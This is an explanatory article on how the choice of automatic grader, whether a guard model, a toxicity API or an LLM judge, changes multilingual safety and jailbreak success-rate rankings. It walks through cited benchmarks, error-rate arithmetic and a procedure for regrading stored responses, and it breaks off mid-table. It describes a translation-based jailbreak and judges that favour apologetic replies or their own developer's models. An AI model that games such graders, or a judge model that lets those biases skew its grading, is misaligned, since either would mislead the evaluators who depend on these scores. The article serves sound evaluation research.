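# How the choice of automatic grader affects multilingual safety rankings

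## What the grader does in a multilingual safety comparison

A multilingual safety comparison measures how often language models comply with harmful requests, such as a request for help robbing a bank, and how much this depends on the language of the request. Researchers translate a set of harmful requests into several languages, send every version to every model and store the responses. A grader, which can be a person or software, then decides whether each response is unsafe. Teams usually use software because testing four models in ten languages can easily produce a hundred thousand responses.

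The unsafe rate is the share of a model's responses in one language that the grader labels unsafe. Many papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. Sorting these rates ranks models or languages by safety, and readers tend to remember the ranking, such as that one model is safer than another or that Bengali is riskier than French. Each rate depends on the grader as well as the model.

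### From prompts to labels

Studies in this area often use two translated prompt sets. One is MultiJail, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They started with 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduces XSafety, a larger benchmark with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, 200 for each of 14 harm types. Most prompts come from a Chinese benchmark, and professional translators corrected the machine translations.

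A third set, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), matters because its makers took unusual care over the grader. It contains 510 harmful behaviours that a tester tries to draw out of a model, 400 of them text-only. The set is in English only, so its results are not direct evidence about any other language.

In the XSafety comparison, for example, Wang and colleagues gave the prompts to four models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM-2, Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat and the open model Vicuna. One of the 14 harm types consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, which need no judgement. For the other 13, they used Google Translate to translate each non-English response into English. They then gave ChatGPT the request and the translated response, formatted as a dialogue between two people, and asked it whether the second person's reply was safe under the harm type in question, with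 an answer starting with yes or no.

The label on a Hindi response therefore depended on a machine translator, a language model and a prompt, used in sequence, and changing any of the three could change it. MultiJail's grader works the same way but uses GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT. Both teams compared their graders with human judgments. Deng and colleagues found close agreement in a pilot (a Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, of 0.86), and Wang and colleagues found the automatic label correct in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. But the first team's evaluators read the Google translations, and the second team recruited its annotators for their English, so neither check would reliably catch a harmful response that the translator had garbled into a harmless one.

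### Kinds of grader

A *guard model* is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with public weights. To grade a response, a guard model usually takes both the request and the response as input, as in *SingGuard* (2026), because a reply like "yes, mix the two" is harmless or dangerous depending on the request.

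Guards differ in what they output. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety study of Arabic models, Llama Guard 4 returns a safe or unsafe label and a harm category, while PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages, also labels whether the response is a refusal. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe, so the same model can serve as two different graders.

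A guard's maker can change its weights and harm list with each release. Users can also give Llama Guard a different harm list in its input, or choose which mode Qwen3Guard uses. A guard's error rate can also differ between languages. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) misses 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English.

A *toxicity API* is a hosted service that scores how toxic a text is. The best known is Google's Perspective API, which will stay in service until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It scores a comment's likely effect on a conversation, with separate attributes such as toxicity, insult, threat and profanity, and it covers 18 languages, according to the vendor profile *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*. The researcher chooses the score above which a text counts as unsafe, and Google holds the model's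 weights. Toxicity scores are also a poor fit for some harms, because a polite guide to tax fraud may contain no toxic words.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that grades responses by following a written prompt. The prompt determines what the judge returns, so its details matter a good deal. Deng and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to ignore the harm in the request, treat a refusal as safe, and label each reply safe, unsafe or invalid. Invalid replies are those that are irrelevant or do not form a natural sentence. XSafety's prompt allows only safe or unsafe, so an incoherent Bengali reply that the first judge would label invalid must be given one of those two labels by the second.

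Newer judges often return a score. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade each response from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe refusal), with 0 for invalid or missing responses, and counted 4 and 5 as safe. Counting 3 as safe too would have changed the grader, even with the same judge model and prompt. A researcher using a commercial judge therefore controls the prompt and the cut-off but not the weights, which the company controls.

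Mazeika and colleagues pointed out that a closed grader can change without notice or disappear within a year, so they trained their own from Llama 2 13B and released it. It resembles a guard model but has a narrower task, which is to check whether the response carried out, or clearly tried to carry out, the particular behaviour the tester asked for. Faulty code for a keylogger counts as a success for the attacker, because the aim is to measure the model's willingness, not its skill. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they used a stricter test, a separate program that checks whether the protected text appears in the response.

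A cruder grading method from earlier work searches the response for fixed strings of words. With this method, the success rate could change by up to 30% depending on where the tester cut off the responses.

### The unsafe rate as a function of three things

It helps to write the unsafe rate with all its inputs showing. For model m, language l and grader g,

r(m, l, g) = (1/N) Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th request in language l, yᵢ is the model's stored response to it, N is the number of responses, and g(xᵢ, yᵢ) is 1 if the grader labels the response unsafe and 0 if it does not. Mazeika and colleagues define their attack success rate in nearly the same way, with the classifier as an explicit term. Most results tables have a row for l and a column for m. The grader appears in the methods section.

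Even N depends on a grading decision about whether to count invalid replies. Deng and colleagues counted them, which makes a model that produces gibberish look safer, while Zhang and colleagues treated them as missing. The choice hardly matters in the 2026 data, where only 0.7% of responses were invalid or missing, but it mattered a great deal for weaker models.

Vicuna on MultiJail is the extreme case. Its published unsafe rate is 57.14% in English, the highest of the ten languages, and 23.49% in Bengali, the eighth highest. But 74.60% of the Bengali replies were invalid. Excluding invalid replies from the denominator in every language, without relabeling any reply, raises Bengali's rate to about 92.5%, the highest of the ten, and moves English, at about 60%, to fifth.

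Changing the judge can move r just as far. Wang and colleagues had people label a sample of ChatGPT's responses and found 7.7% unsafe; ChatGPT, grading itself, labelled 9.3% unsafe. When they tried other judges on ChatGPT's responses, Gemini labelled 44.8% unsafe and Claude-3 85.1%. The rates from a judge that strict can't be trusted, but they might still put the models in the right order if the judge is too strict with all of them to a similar degree.

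### One table, two rankings

Wang and colleagues report these unsafe rates, in percent, for XSafety with ChatGPT as the grader. A dash marks a language the model does not support.

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Spanish | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| Arabic | 9.2 | 17.4 | – | 56.6 |
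| Russian | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| German | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Japanese | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |

Each column of the table shows the order of languages for one model. Chinese is the second-safest language for ChatGPT, after English, but the third most unsafe for PaLM-2. Each row shows the order of models within one language. The safest model is ChatGPT in English, Vicuna in French and PaLM-2 in Hindi.

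Ranking models across all languages also requires choosing how to pool the rows. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by reworking the same table. ChatGPT ranks first by the average over languages, but PaLM-2 ranks first by each model's worst language, because its worst rate is 29.9% (Japanese) and ChatGPT's is 37.4% (Bengali). Two papers can therefore publish opposite rankings from identical labels, so it is worth checking how each pooled its results before attributing the disagreement to the grader.

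Changing the grader can affect the ranking of languages and the ranking of models differently. Wang and colleagues had people regrade responses from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 in eight languages. For ChatGPT, the order of languages changed. Spanish went from third safest under the automatic grader, with 8.0% of responses judged unsafe, to second most unsafe under the human graders, with 9.5%. Hindi went from most unsafe to third most unsafe. The order of the two models stayed the same in all eight languages. This is expected given the size of the gaps, since the models are more than ten points apart in almost every language, while ChatGPT's scores across languages, excluding English, are within seven points of each other. With 250 responses for each model and language, a percentage point is only two or three responses, so the human order of languages may also be partly noise.

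Changing the grader can also reorder the models without reordering the languages. In an invented example, one grader gives model A unsafe rates of 5%, 10% and 15% in English, Thai and Swahili, and model B rates of 7%, 12% and 17%. A second grader is stricter about a habit that only A has, such as opening with a warning and then answering in outline, which adds four percentage points to A's rate in each language. At 9%, 14% and 19%, A now has a higher unsafe rate than B in every language, but the order of languages is unchanged for both models. Checking whether one ranking holds under a different grader therefore gives little evidence about whether the other does.

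Published results give some reason to want both checks. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader in 2023 and found English the safest language on MultiJail, with ChatGPT's unsafe rate at 0.63% in English and 28.25% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade responses to the same prompts in 2026 and found English the most unsafe language overall, with 22 of their 61 model configurations (a model at a particular sampling setting) failing most often in English. The models had also changed, which probably explains much of the reversal. Zhang and colleagues read 300 requests and responses from the configurations that did worst in English and found the labels correct. Still, the two papers used different models and different graders, so comparing their results cannot show how much each change contributed.

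A table of multilingual safety rankings normally shows the results of one grader, but a careful researcher could have chosen a different guard model, a judge with a differently worded prompt, or a stricter cut-off. Readers can't tell from those results alone whether the order would stay the same under another reasonable grader.

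## When a change of grader can reorder a ranking

The order of a ranking changes when the grader makes more mistakes, or different mistakes, in some languages or on some models than on others. A stricter grader raises every unsafe rate, but that alone does not change the order.

### The condition

Suppose a share p of a model's responses in one language is truly unsafe under some fixed definition. The grader flags a share s of the unsafe responses (its detection rate) and a share f of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). On average it reports an unsafe rate of

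r = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

If s and f are the same in languages A and B, the reported rates differ by

r(B) − r(A) = (s − f)(p(B) − p(A)).

As long as s exceeds f, the measured difference has the same sign as the true difference, so the order stays the same even though the rates shift. The same holds when comparing two models. A grader that catches only 60% of harmful responses still ranks correctly if it catches 60% for every language and model.

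Sampling noise can still reorder a ranking. An inaccurate grader shrinks the gaps between languages, so random grading errors matter more. With s = 0.60 and f = 0.10, for example, a true gap of four points becomes two. With 315 responses per language, a true rate of 10%, s = 0.90 and f = 0.02, independent grading errors alone give a reported rate a standard deviation of about one point, so two equally accurate graders can easily rank languages differently when they are a point or two apart.

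The choice of prompts also adds noise. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated moderation systems with the same true error rate of 10% in ten languages. The highest and lowest observed rates differed by an average of 9.2 points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. The same arithmetic applies to unsafe rates.

Apart from noise, a change of grader can reorder the ranking only if s or f differs between languages. In a constructed example, 10% of responses in language A and 14% in language B are truly unsafe.

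| Grader | s and f in A | s and f in B | Reported rate in A | Reported rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.02 | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Second | 0.90, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.01 | 10.8% | 9.3% |

The first grader correctly ranks A as safer. The second misses more of the harm in B, so it ranks B as safer. With f at 0.01 in B, any detection rate below 71% there would also reverse the order.

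When most responses are safe, false alarms shift the reported rate more than missed harm does. In language B, one extra point of false alarms adds 0.86 points to the reported rate, while one point of lost detection removes only 0.14. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports both kinds of error for its multilingual guard. As noted earlier, the guard misses a much larger share of harm in Hindi than in English, nearly five times as large, but it also flags 12.8% of safe Hindi responses against 4.7% of safe English ones. If the true rate were 10% in both languages, the reported rates would be 19.3% for Hindi and 13.8% for English, and Hindi would look riskier. If the true rate in both were above about 32%, the missed harm would outweigh the false alarms and Hindi would look safer.

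Errors that depend only on the language can't reorder models within that language, because the same s and f apply to every model. They can reorder models on an average over languages, because a language with a small s − f has less effect on the differences between averages. The second grader above would reorder two invented models, X and Y. Model X has true rates of 5% in A and 22% in B, and model Y has 12% and 14%. Y is safer on average, at 13.0% against 13.5%, but the grader reports 10.9% for Y and 10.2% for X, which makes X look safer.

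### Uneven language coverage

Graders learn from far more text in some languages than in others. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) used two graders on MultiJail prompts. "Qwen Guard" is Qwen3Guard, and "Gemma Guard" is an LLM judge that runs the general model Gemma 3 27B with Llama Guard 3's prompt. They measured both graders' accuracy against human labels on 50 prompts per language. The table shows those accuracies and the unsafe rates each grader gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the benchmark.

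| Language | Accuracy, Qwen Guard | Accuracy, Gemma Guard | Unsafe rate, Qwen Guard | Unsafe rate, Gemma Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% | 36.6% | 42.8% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% | 42.8% | 47.4% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% | 14.7% | 55.9% |

Swahili is the most unsafe of the four languages under Gemma Guard and the safest under Qwen Guard. The graders' accuracies in Swahili differ by six points, or three responses out of 50, but their unsafe rates differ by 41 points. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms, so the published accuracies can't show whether Qwen Guard is missing most of the Swahili harm, Gemma Guard is flagging harmless replies, or both.

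The human labels are also less reliable outside Korean. Shin and Hwang had GPT-5 translate every response into Korean before people labelled it, so some of the apparent decline in Swahili may come from the translation.

A grader can have high overall accuracy and still miss much of the harm. *SingGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 reaches 92.1% accuracy on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, but in the same results it detects only 57.5% of the unsafe responses. Only about one in six responses in the benchmark is unsafe, so a grader that labeled every response safe would be about 83% accurate.

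Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, ran five safety classifiers (OpenAI's moderation API, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian) on four datasets that together cover 18 languages. All five caught more harmful prompts in some languages than in others. The smaller Granite model, from the best-performing family, flagged the English version of a question about how to make a train crash but passed the Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese versions as safe.

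For the one dataset that also contained safe prompts, Vajjala reported the two Granite models' accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts separately. Both models flagged too many safe prompts, and the gap between accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts was much larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Both error rates varied by language, but the tests used prompts rather than model responses, so the numbers do not carry over directly to a safety comparison.

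Two guards can also differ in how their errors change between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as counter-speech. Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the hateful statements in English and 63.4% in Arabic, and flagged 26.2% of the harmless ones in English and 28.7% in Arabic. PolyGuard missed fewer hateful statements (0.7% in English and 15.9% in Arabic) but flagged more harmless ones (60.7% and 69.0%).

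If 20% of the statements were hateful in both languages, then at those error rates Qwen3Guard would flag 39% of the English statements and 30% of the Arabic ones, while PolyGuard would flag 68% and 72%. The two guards would rank the languages in opposite orders even though the true rates were equal. The cases were deliberately hard, and neither guard was built to moderate hate speech, so the error rates in an ordinary safety comparison should be lower.

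### One judge across translations

LLM judges have the same problem even when the content is identical. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on parallel material covering 25 languages in all. The tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue; none was about safety. The models judged each dataset's reference answers, which should all count as correct, either as correct or incorrect or for quality on a scale of 1 to 5. A consistent judge would give an answer the same label in every language.

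Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and computed Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, where 1 is full agreement. The 25 yes-or-no results in their main table average 0.24. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge overall. Agreement with the English labels was generally higher for European languages and was close to zero for Llama 3.3 on mathematics in Telugu.

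A kappa of 0.3 here can still mean that a judge's labels mostly match across languages. Every answer was correct, so a good judge labels almost all of them correct, and kappa discounts the agreement that would be expected by chance when one label is so common. GPT-3.5 was 97.7% accurate on one question-answering set but had a kappa of 0.14. Together, these figures imply that its labels for the same answer in two languages matched about 96% of the time.

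The design also measures only one kind of error, the rejection of a correct answer. Low agreement does not by itself reorder languages, because a judge could make its mistakes on different items in each language and still produce the same overall rate. Mistakes affect a ranking when they lean one way in some languages, and kappa does not show whether they do.

In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave judge models a coherent reading-comprehension exercise and a scrambled one, each in 122 languages. In languages with little training text, the judges scored the coherent exercise lower and the scrambled one higher. One judge, Prometheus 2, gave the same coherent exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it reported a flaw that did not exist.

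If judges behave this way when grading safety, s falls and f rises in low-resource languages. The reported rates for those languages then move towards the middle, so a very safe language looks less safe than it is and a very unsafe one looks safer. In the same benchmark's safety section, where the judge must prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, accuracy was 18.4% lower in low-resource languages than in English.

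### Different definitions of unsafe

So far p has been fixed, but graders with different harm lists measure different things, so each has its own p. Two graders can both be accurate by their own standards and still rank models differently. HaloGuard 2.0 treats a rude reply as safe if it gives no harmful help, while a toxicity API is designed to flag rudeness. HaloGuard 2.0 would therefore rank a model that insults people as safer than one that politely explains how to steal a car, and the toxicity API would rank them the other way round.

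Graders differ in which harms they cover. In Vajjala's comparison, ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm and Llama Guard 3 covers thirteen, including defamation and elections. Vajjala thinks narrow coverage partly explains ShieldGemma's poor results, but Llama Guard 3 had the longest list and also did poorly.

The HaloGuard developers reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their guard had made on mostly public English benchmarks. They attributed 18.1% to policy disagreement, meaning that the benchmark and the guard used different boundaries between safe and unsafe content, and 19.4% to mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Some errors fell into both groups.

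Changing a grader's cut-off also changes what counts as unsafe, by different amounts in different languages. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 41% of Sabadin and colleagues' harmless English cases and 23% of those in Hindi written in Latin script. Counting its "controversial" label as unsafe raised the Hindi figure to 68% and the figures for the other ten languages to between 78% and 85%.

The unsafe rate also depends on how invalid replies are treated. Counting them as safe makes a model look safer in languages where it often breaks down, as Vicuna did in Bengali. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) leaves them out and reports an unsafe rate of 9.0% for the model Apertus-70B in Amharic. But Apertus repeats itself endlessly on most Amharic prompts, so the figure covers only the minority on which it stays coherent. Counting the repetitive replies as safe would bring the rate below 4.5%.

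### Errors that depend on the model

A change of grader can reorder models within one language only if a grader treats some models' responses differently from others', for example because of their style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 LLM judges by asking which of two responses was safer. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the response with the apology almost every time. Most judges also tended to prefer it, while Command R tended to prefer the response without it.

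In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, first unchanged and then with the apology added to every response from one of them. The apology raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points for five of the 11 judges. Making responses wordier without changing their meaning changed the win rate by less than 2.5 points for every judge.

The published examples are in English, and the judges date from 2023 and 2024. Those judges chose between two responses, which is a different task from labelling one. But HaloGuard's developers found the same weakness in an earlier version of their guard, which labels single responses and passed harmful answers that opened with one sentence of refusal. Such a grader has a lower s for any model that often apologises and then complies. If the model apologises more in some languages than in others, the order of languages can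 change as well.

A judge may also favour responses from its own model family. Fu and Liu cite earlier work in which language models preferred their own output, though that work was not specifically about safety. The XSafety data show no sign of this preference, since ChatGPT labelled slightly more of its own responses unsafe than people did.

Shin and Hwang's results fit better with the idea that a grader favours models from its own developer. Switching from Gemma Guard to Qwen Guard lowers the average unsafe rate over four languages by 13.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, which shares a developer with Qwen Guard. In Telugu, the switch reverses the ranking. Llama has the lower unsafe rate under Gemma Guard (47.4% against 50.0%), while Qwen has the lower rate under Qwen Guard (33.5% against 42.8%). Favouritism is only one possible reason. The two models may also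 differ in how often they produce broken text, which the graders could treat differently. The gap between the models in Telugu under Gemma Guard is also only about eight responses out of 315.

### Translation before grading

When a study translates responses before grading them, s and f describe the translator and the grader together, and translators are usually worse in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues warn that machine translation also leaves clumsy phrasing that can sway a judge even when the meaning is preserved. In their safety section, the machine-translated harmful answers read less fluently than the refusals, so a judge could sometimes correctly pick the refusal because it was more fluent, not because it was safer.

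Translating the grader's instructions can also change its scores. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used 30 questions about asylum, each in English and Farsi, and graded three models' answers against the same policy, once in English and once in Farsi. When only the policy's language changed, the score from one grader, Glider, moved by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

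Another grader, FlowJudge, rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers safer than its English ones under the English policy (4.65 against 4.20 out of 5). Under the Farsi policy, it rated the English answers very slightly safer (4.86 against 4.82). The one human rater, a fluent Farsi speaker, also rated the English answers safer, but by a much wider margin (4.10 against 3.55). With 30 questions and a single run of each grader, the 0.04-point difference could easily be noise.

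## How to test a ranking by regrading stored responses

Regrading means scoring stored responses again with a different grader. The models, prompts and responses stay fixed, so any change in the ranking comes from the labels. A team that has kept its responses can run the test without querying the models again.

### Setting up the test

The first step is to save the full text of each response with its model, language, prompt number and sampling settings, and to give every grader the same file.

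Regrading stored responses can go wrong when a study allows several attempts per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a set of attacks on three models with 50 requests. One attack translated each request into four low-resource languages, which gave four responses per request. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any of the four lacked a refusal phrase, and gave a success rate of 96.0%. A trained classifier graded only one response, picked by a separate scorer, and gave 62.7%. A Qwen3 judge scored all four, with the highest score counting, and gave 2.7%. Some of that gap may come from how each method chose among the four responses, so a study that keeps the best of several attempts should also use the same chosen response for every grader.

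The next step is to choose graders that differ in kind and maker. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, though only in English. They ran eight graders on the same 2,080 responses from two Llama models: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers (Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation API) and GPT-4o with four different prompts. In a multilingual test, the four GPT-4o prompts would be less independent than four separate graders, because a judge that reads Swahili badly does so under every prompt.

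A judge may be lenient towards its own developer's models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges scored 200 answers from four models, and the models' apparent order changed when each model's score excluded the judge from its own provider.

Every grader should then score every model's responses in every language. Suppose one grader scores only the English responses and reports 5% unsafe, while another scores only the Swahili ones and reports 20%. The 15-point gap could come from the languages, the graders or both, and the data cannot separate them. If both graders score both languages, the gap between English and Swahili can be measured separately for each grader. A grader that is equally strict in both languages adds the same amount to both scores, so its strictness cancels out of the gap. *CyclicJudge* (2026) relies on the same cancellation to estimate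 how much scores vary between responses. Xinran Zhang acknowledges that one experiment in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) is partly confounded in this way, because each judge model received different prompts.

A grader's extra strictness towards a particular language or model doesn't cancel out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large a benchmark with LLM judges needs to be, points out that when this error concerns models, only adding judges reduces it, not adding test items. If money is short, it is better to have all the graders score the same random subset of prompts, in every language, than to divide the full set among them. The paper also uses three runs of each judge, since a single run cannot show how much a judge varies by chance.

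### Rules to fix before grading

Invalid replies and unreadable grader outputs need separate rules, set before anyone sees the results. An invalid reply is a fault in the model's response, and it can make the unsafe rate look low, as *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) warns about small models in Swahili. Many guard models have no label for such replies. The simplest solution is to label each response as valid or invalid once, use that label with every grader, and report the unsafe rate with and without the invalid replies. If each grader judges validity separately, the unsafe rates differ in their denominators as well as in their safety labels.

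An unreadable output is a grading failure, such as a judge's answer that does not follow the requested format. In Xinran Zhang's main experiment, 4.6% of the outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were unreadable. Counting them as safe made almost no difference, but counting them as harmful widened the gap between the highest and lowest rates across 12 prompt wordings from 2.1 to 5.5 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.2 to 8.8 points for MiniMax M2. These were the two safest models, and when a model gives few unsafe responses, a small number of failed gradings can outnumber them.

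Papers also differ in how they handle blocked items. In the medical study, which used Grok as one of its judges, Grok's provider blocked two of the 200 items, and the authors removed them from that judge's denominator only. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts provider blocks and API errors as refusals without consulting its LLM judge, so a model with an unreliable connection would look safer. Reporting the number of failures for each language helps under any rule, because failures concentrated in one language can change the ranking on their own.

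### The human-labelled sample

The test also needs a human-labelled sample in each language, because disagreement between graders does not show which one is wrong. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labelled 100 responses in each of nine languages. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance) ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English. Where annotators disagree, a grader's apparent errors partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

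The sample gives estimates of the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes for judges in general. Since the reported rate is r = f + (s − f)p, the true rate follows by rearranging:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Both error rates should be measured on responses in the same language as r. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one shared sample to correct several models without justification, and sharing one across languages carries the same risk. The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close. If they differ by 0.2, a one-point error in r becomes a five-point error in p.

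Unsafe responses are often rare, so a random sample of 100 may contain only ten, too few to estimate s well. Researchers can label more of the responses that the grader flagged, but they then have to weight the results by each group's share of all responses. Suppose a grader flags 10% of responses, and people find 45 unsafe responses among 50 flagged ones and five among 50 unflagged ones. Without weights, the grader seems to catch 45 of 50 unsafe responses, or 90%. With weights, unsafe flagged responses make up 9% of all responses (90% of 10%), and unsafe unflagged responses make up another 9% (10% of 90%), so the detection rate is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

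In the part of the data that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand, all eight graders gave the same label to 928 of 1,040 responses. Reading the other 112 is a quick way to find out why graders differ, but labelling only those responses cannot give s or f, because graders can all make the same mistake. The hand labels all came from one person, the first author, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

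The last step is to compute everything for each language before pooling. In their study of 61 model configurations, Zhang and colleagues had two people check GPT-5.2's labels on 300 responses, 30 per language. The first person's overall kappa with GPT-5.2 was 0.82, but it was 0.56 in Chinese, 0.60 in Javanese and 0.61 in Bengali. Two or three labels can change kappa substantially in a sample of 30, so these figures do not prove that GPT-5.2 is a poor judge in those languages, but they do show that the overall kappa is weak evidence about any single language.

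The same results give a reason to distrust checks that rely on translation. Both people agreed perfectly with the judge in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, where the team used Google Translate. The three languages for which the team used native speakers (Bengali, Chinese and Thai) were among the four with the lowest average agreement. The sample is too small to be sure of the pattern.

### Measures and what they miss

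The simplest measure is the change in the unsafe rate, in percentage points, for each model and language:

Δ(m, l) = 100 × [r(m, l, g₂) − r(m, l, g₁)].

Small changes in scores can still reorder models that are close together. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, regraded the same responses with two other judges in place of GPT-5. No score moved by more than 1.5 points. But three models had been within 1.9 points of one another, and one of them fell from first to last among the three when Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge.

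Two graders can also report similar rates while flagging different responses. Of the 1,040 responses above, the person labelled 48 (4.6%) unsafe and OpenAI's moderation API flagged 58 (5.6%), but only 13 responses were in both groups.

Cohen's kappa picks this up. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of responses on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags anything. In this case pₒ is 0.923 and pₑ is 0.903, because both flag so few responses. Kappa is therefore only 0.21 despite 92% agreement.

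A table of paired labels shows the direction of the disagreement, which kappa does not measure. This one comes from *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents in which two LLM judges marked the same checklist items.

| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

The judges agree on 93% of the items, with a kappa of 0.72. DeepSeek is the stricter judge in nearly all the disagreements. On a related subset, the two judges' rankings of seven models had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, the value produced by swapping one pair of adjacent models. DeepSeek's strictness apparently affected the models evenly enough to leave their order almost unchanged.

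Pooling languages can also inflate kappa. Suppose two graders each flag 10% of the responses in one language and 60% in another, but flag responses independently within each language, so kappa is zero in both. Pooling equal numbers of responses from each language gives a kappa of 0.27, only because both graders flag more in the second language. Multilingual data are prone to this problem because unsafe rates can differ widely between languages.

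Kendall's tau compares rankings instead of labels. It looks at every pair of languages (or models) and asks whether two graders put them in the same order. The version called tau-b allows for ties, and *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, gives it as

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)],

where C is the number of pairs in the same order under both graders, D is the number in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that tie only under the first or only under the second grader.

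Tau-b counts a swap between two languages the same whether they differ by one response or fifty. A few languages that are far safer or far riskier than the rest can also keep tau-b high, because every pair that includes one of them is easy to order. A high value is not evidence that the rates are right. *K-Bench* (2026) found that three judges put 1,602 runs of scientific tasks in nearly the same order, but warns that such a panel can still be wrong about the level of the scores.

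The last measure, swap frequency, is how often two graders put a pair of languages in opposite orders when the prompts are resampled. For MultiJail, you draw 315 prompt numbers at random with replacement. You keep each prompt's labels from all languages and graders together, because a prompt that works in Thai is more likely to work in Korean too. You then recompute the rates and note whether the two graders order the pair differently. You repeat this at least a thousand times and calculate the share of samples with opposite orders.

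A swap frequency near zero means that the two graders order the two models the same way for almost any mix of test prompts. A high frequency can still involve a trivial gap between the models, so it should appear beside the gap in points. The frequency also depends on the number of graders. Xinran Zhang reports that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped in 83.6% of resamples, but counts a swap whenever any two of 12 grading prompts disagreed about the order. Twelve grading prompts form 66 pairs, so that figure should be much higher than one from a test with two graders. Resampling test prompts also doesn't measure whether the models would answer differently if asked again.

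### A worked example with two judges

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) published enough data in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* to work through most of this test. They trained small models on another model's refusals and tested them on MultiJail. To check their judge, GPT-4o, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 regrade one Llama 3 8B model's responses in all ten languages.

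| Language | GPT-4o: safe | unsafe | invalid | Claude: safe | unsafe | invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 305 | 9 | 0 | 307 | 8 | 0 |
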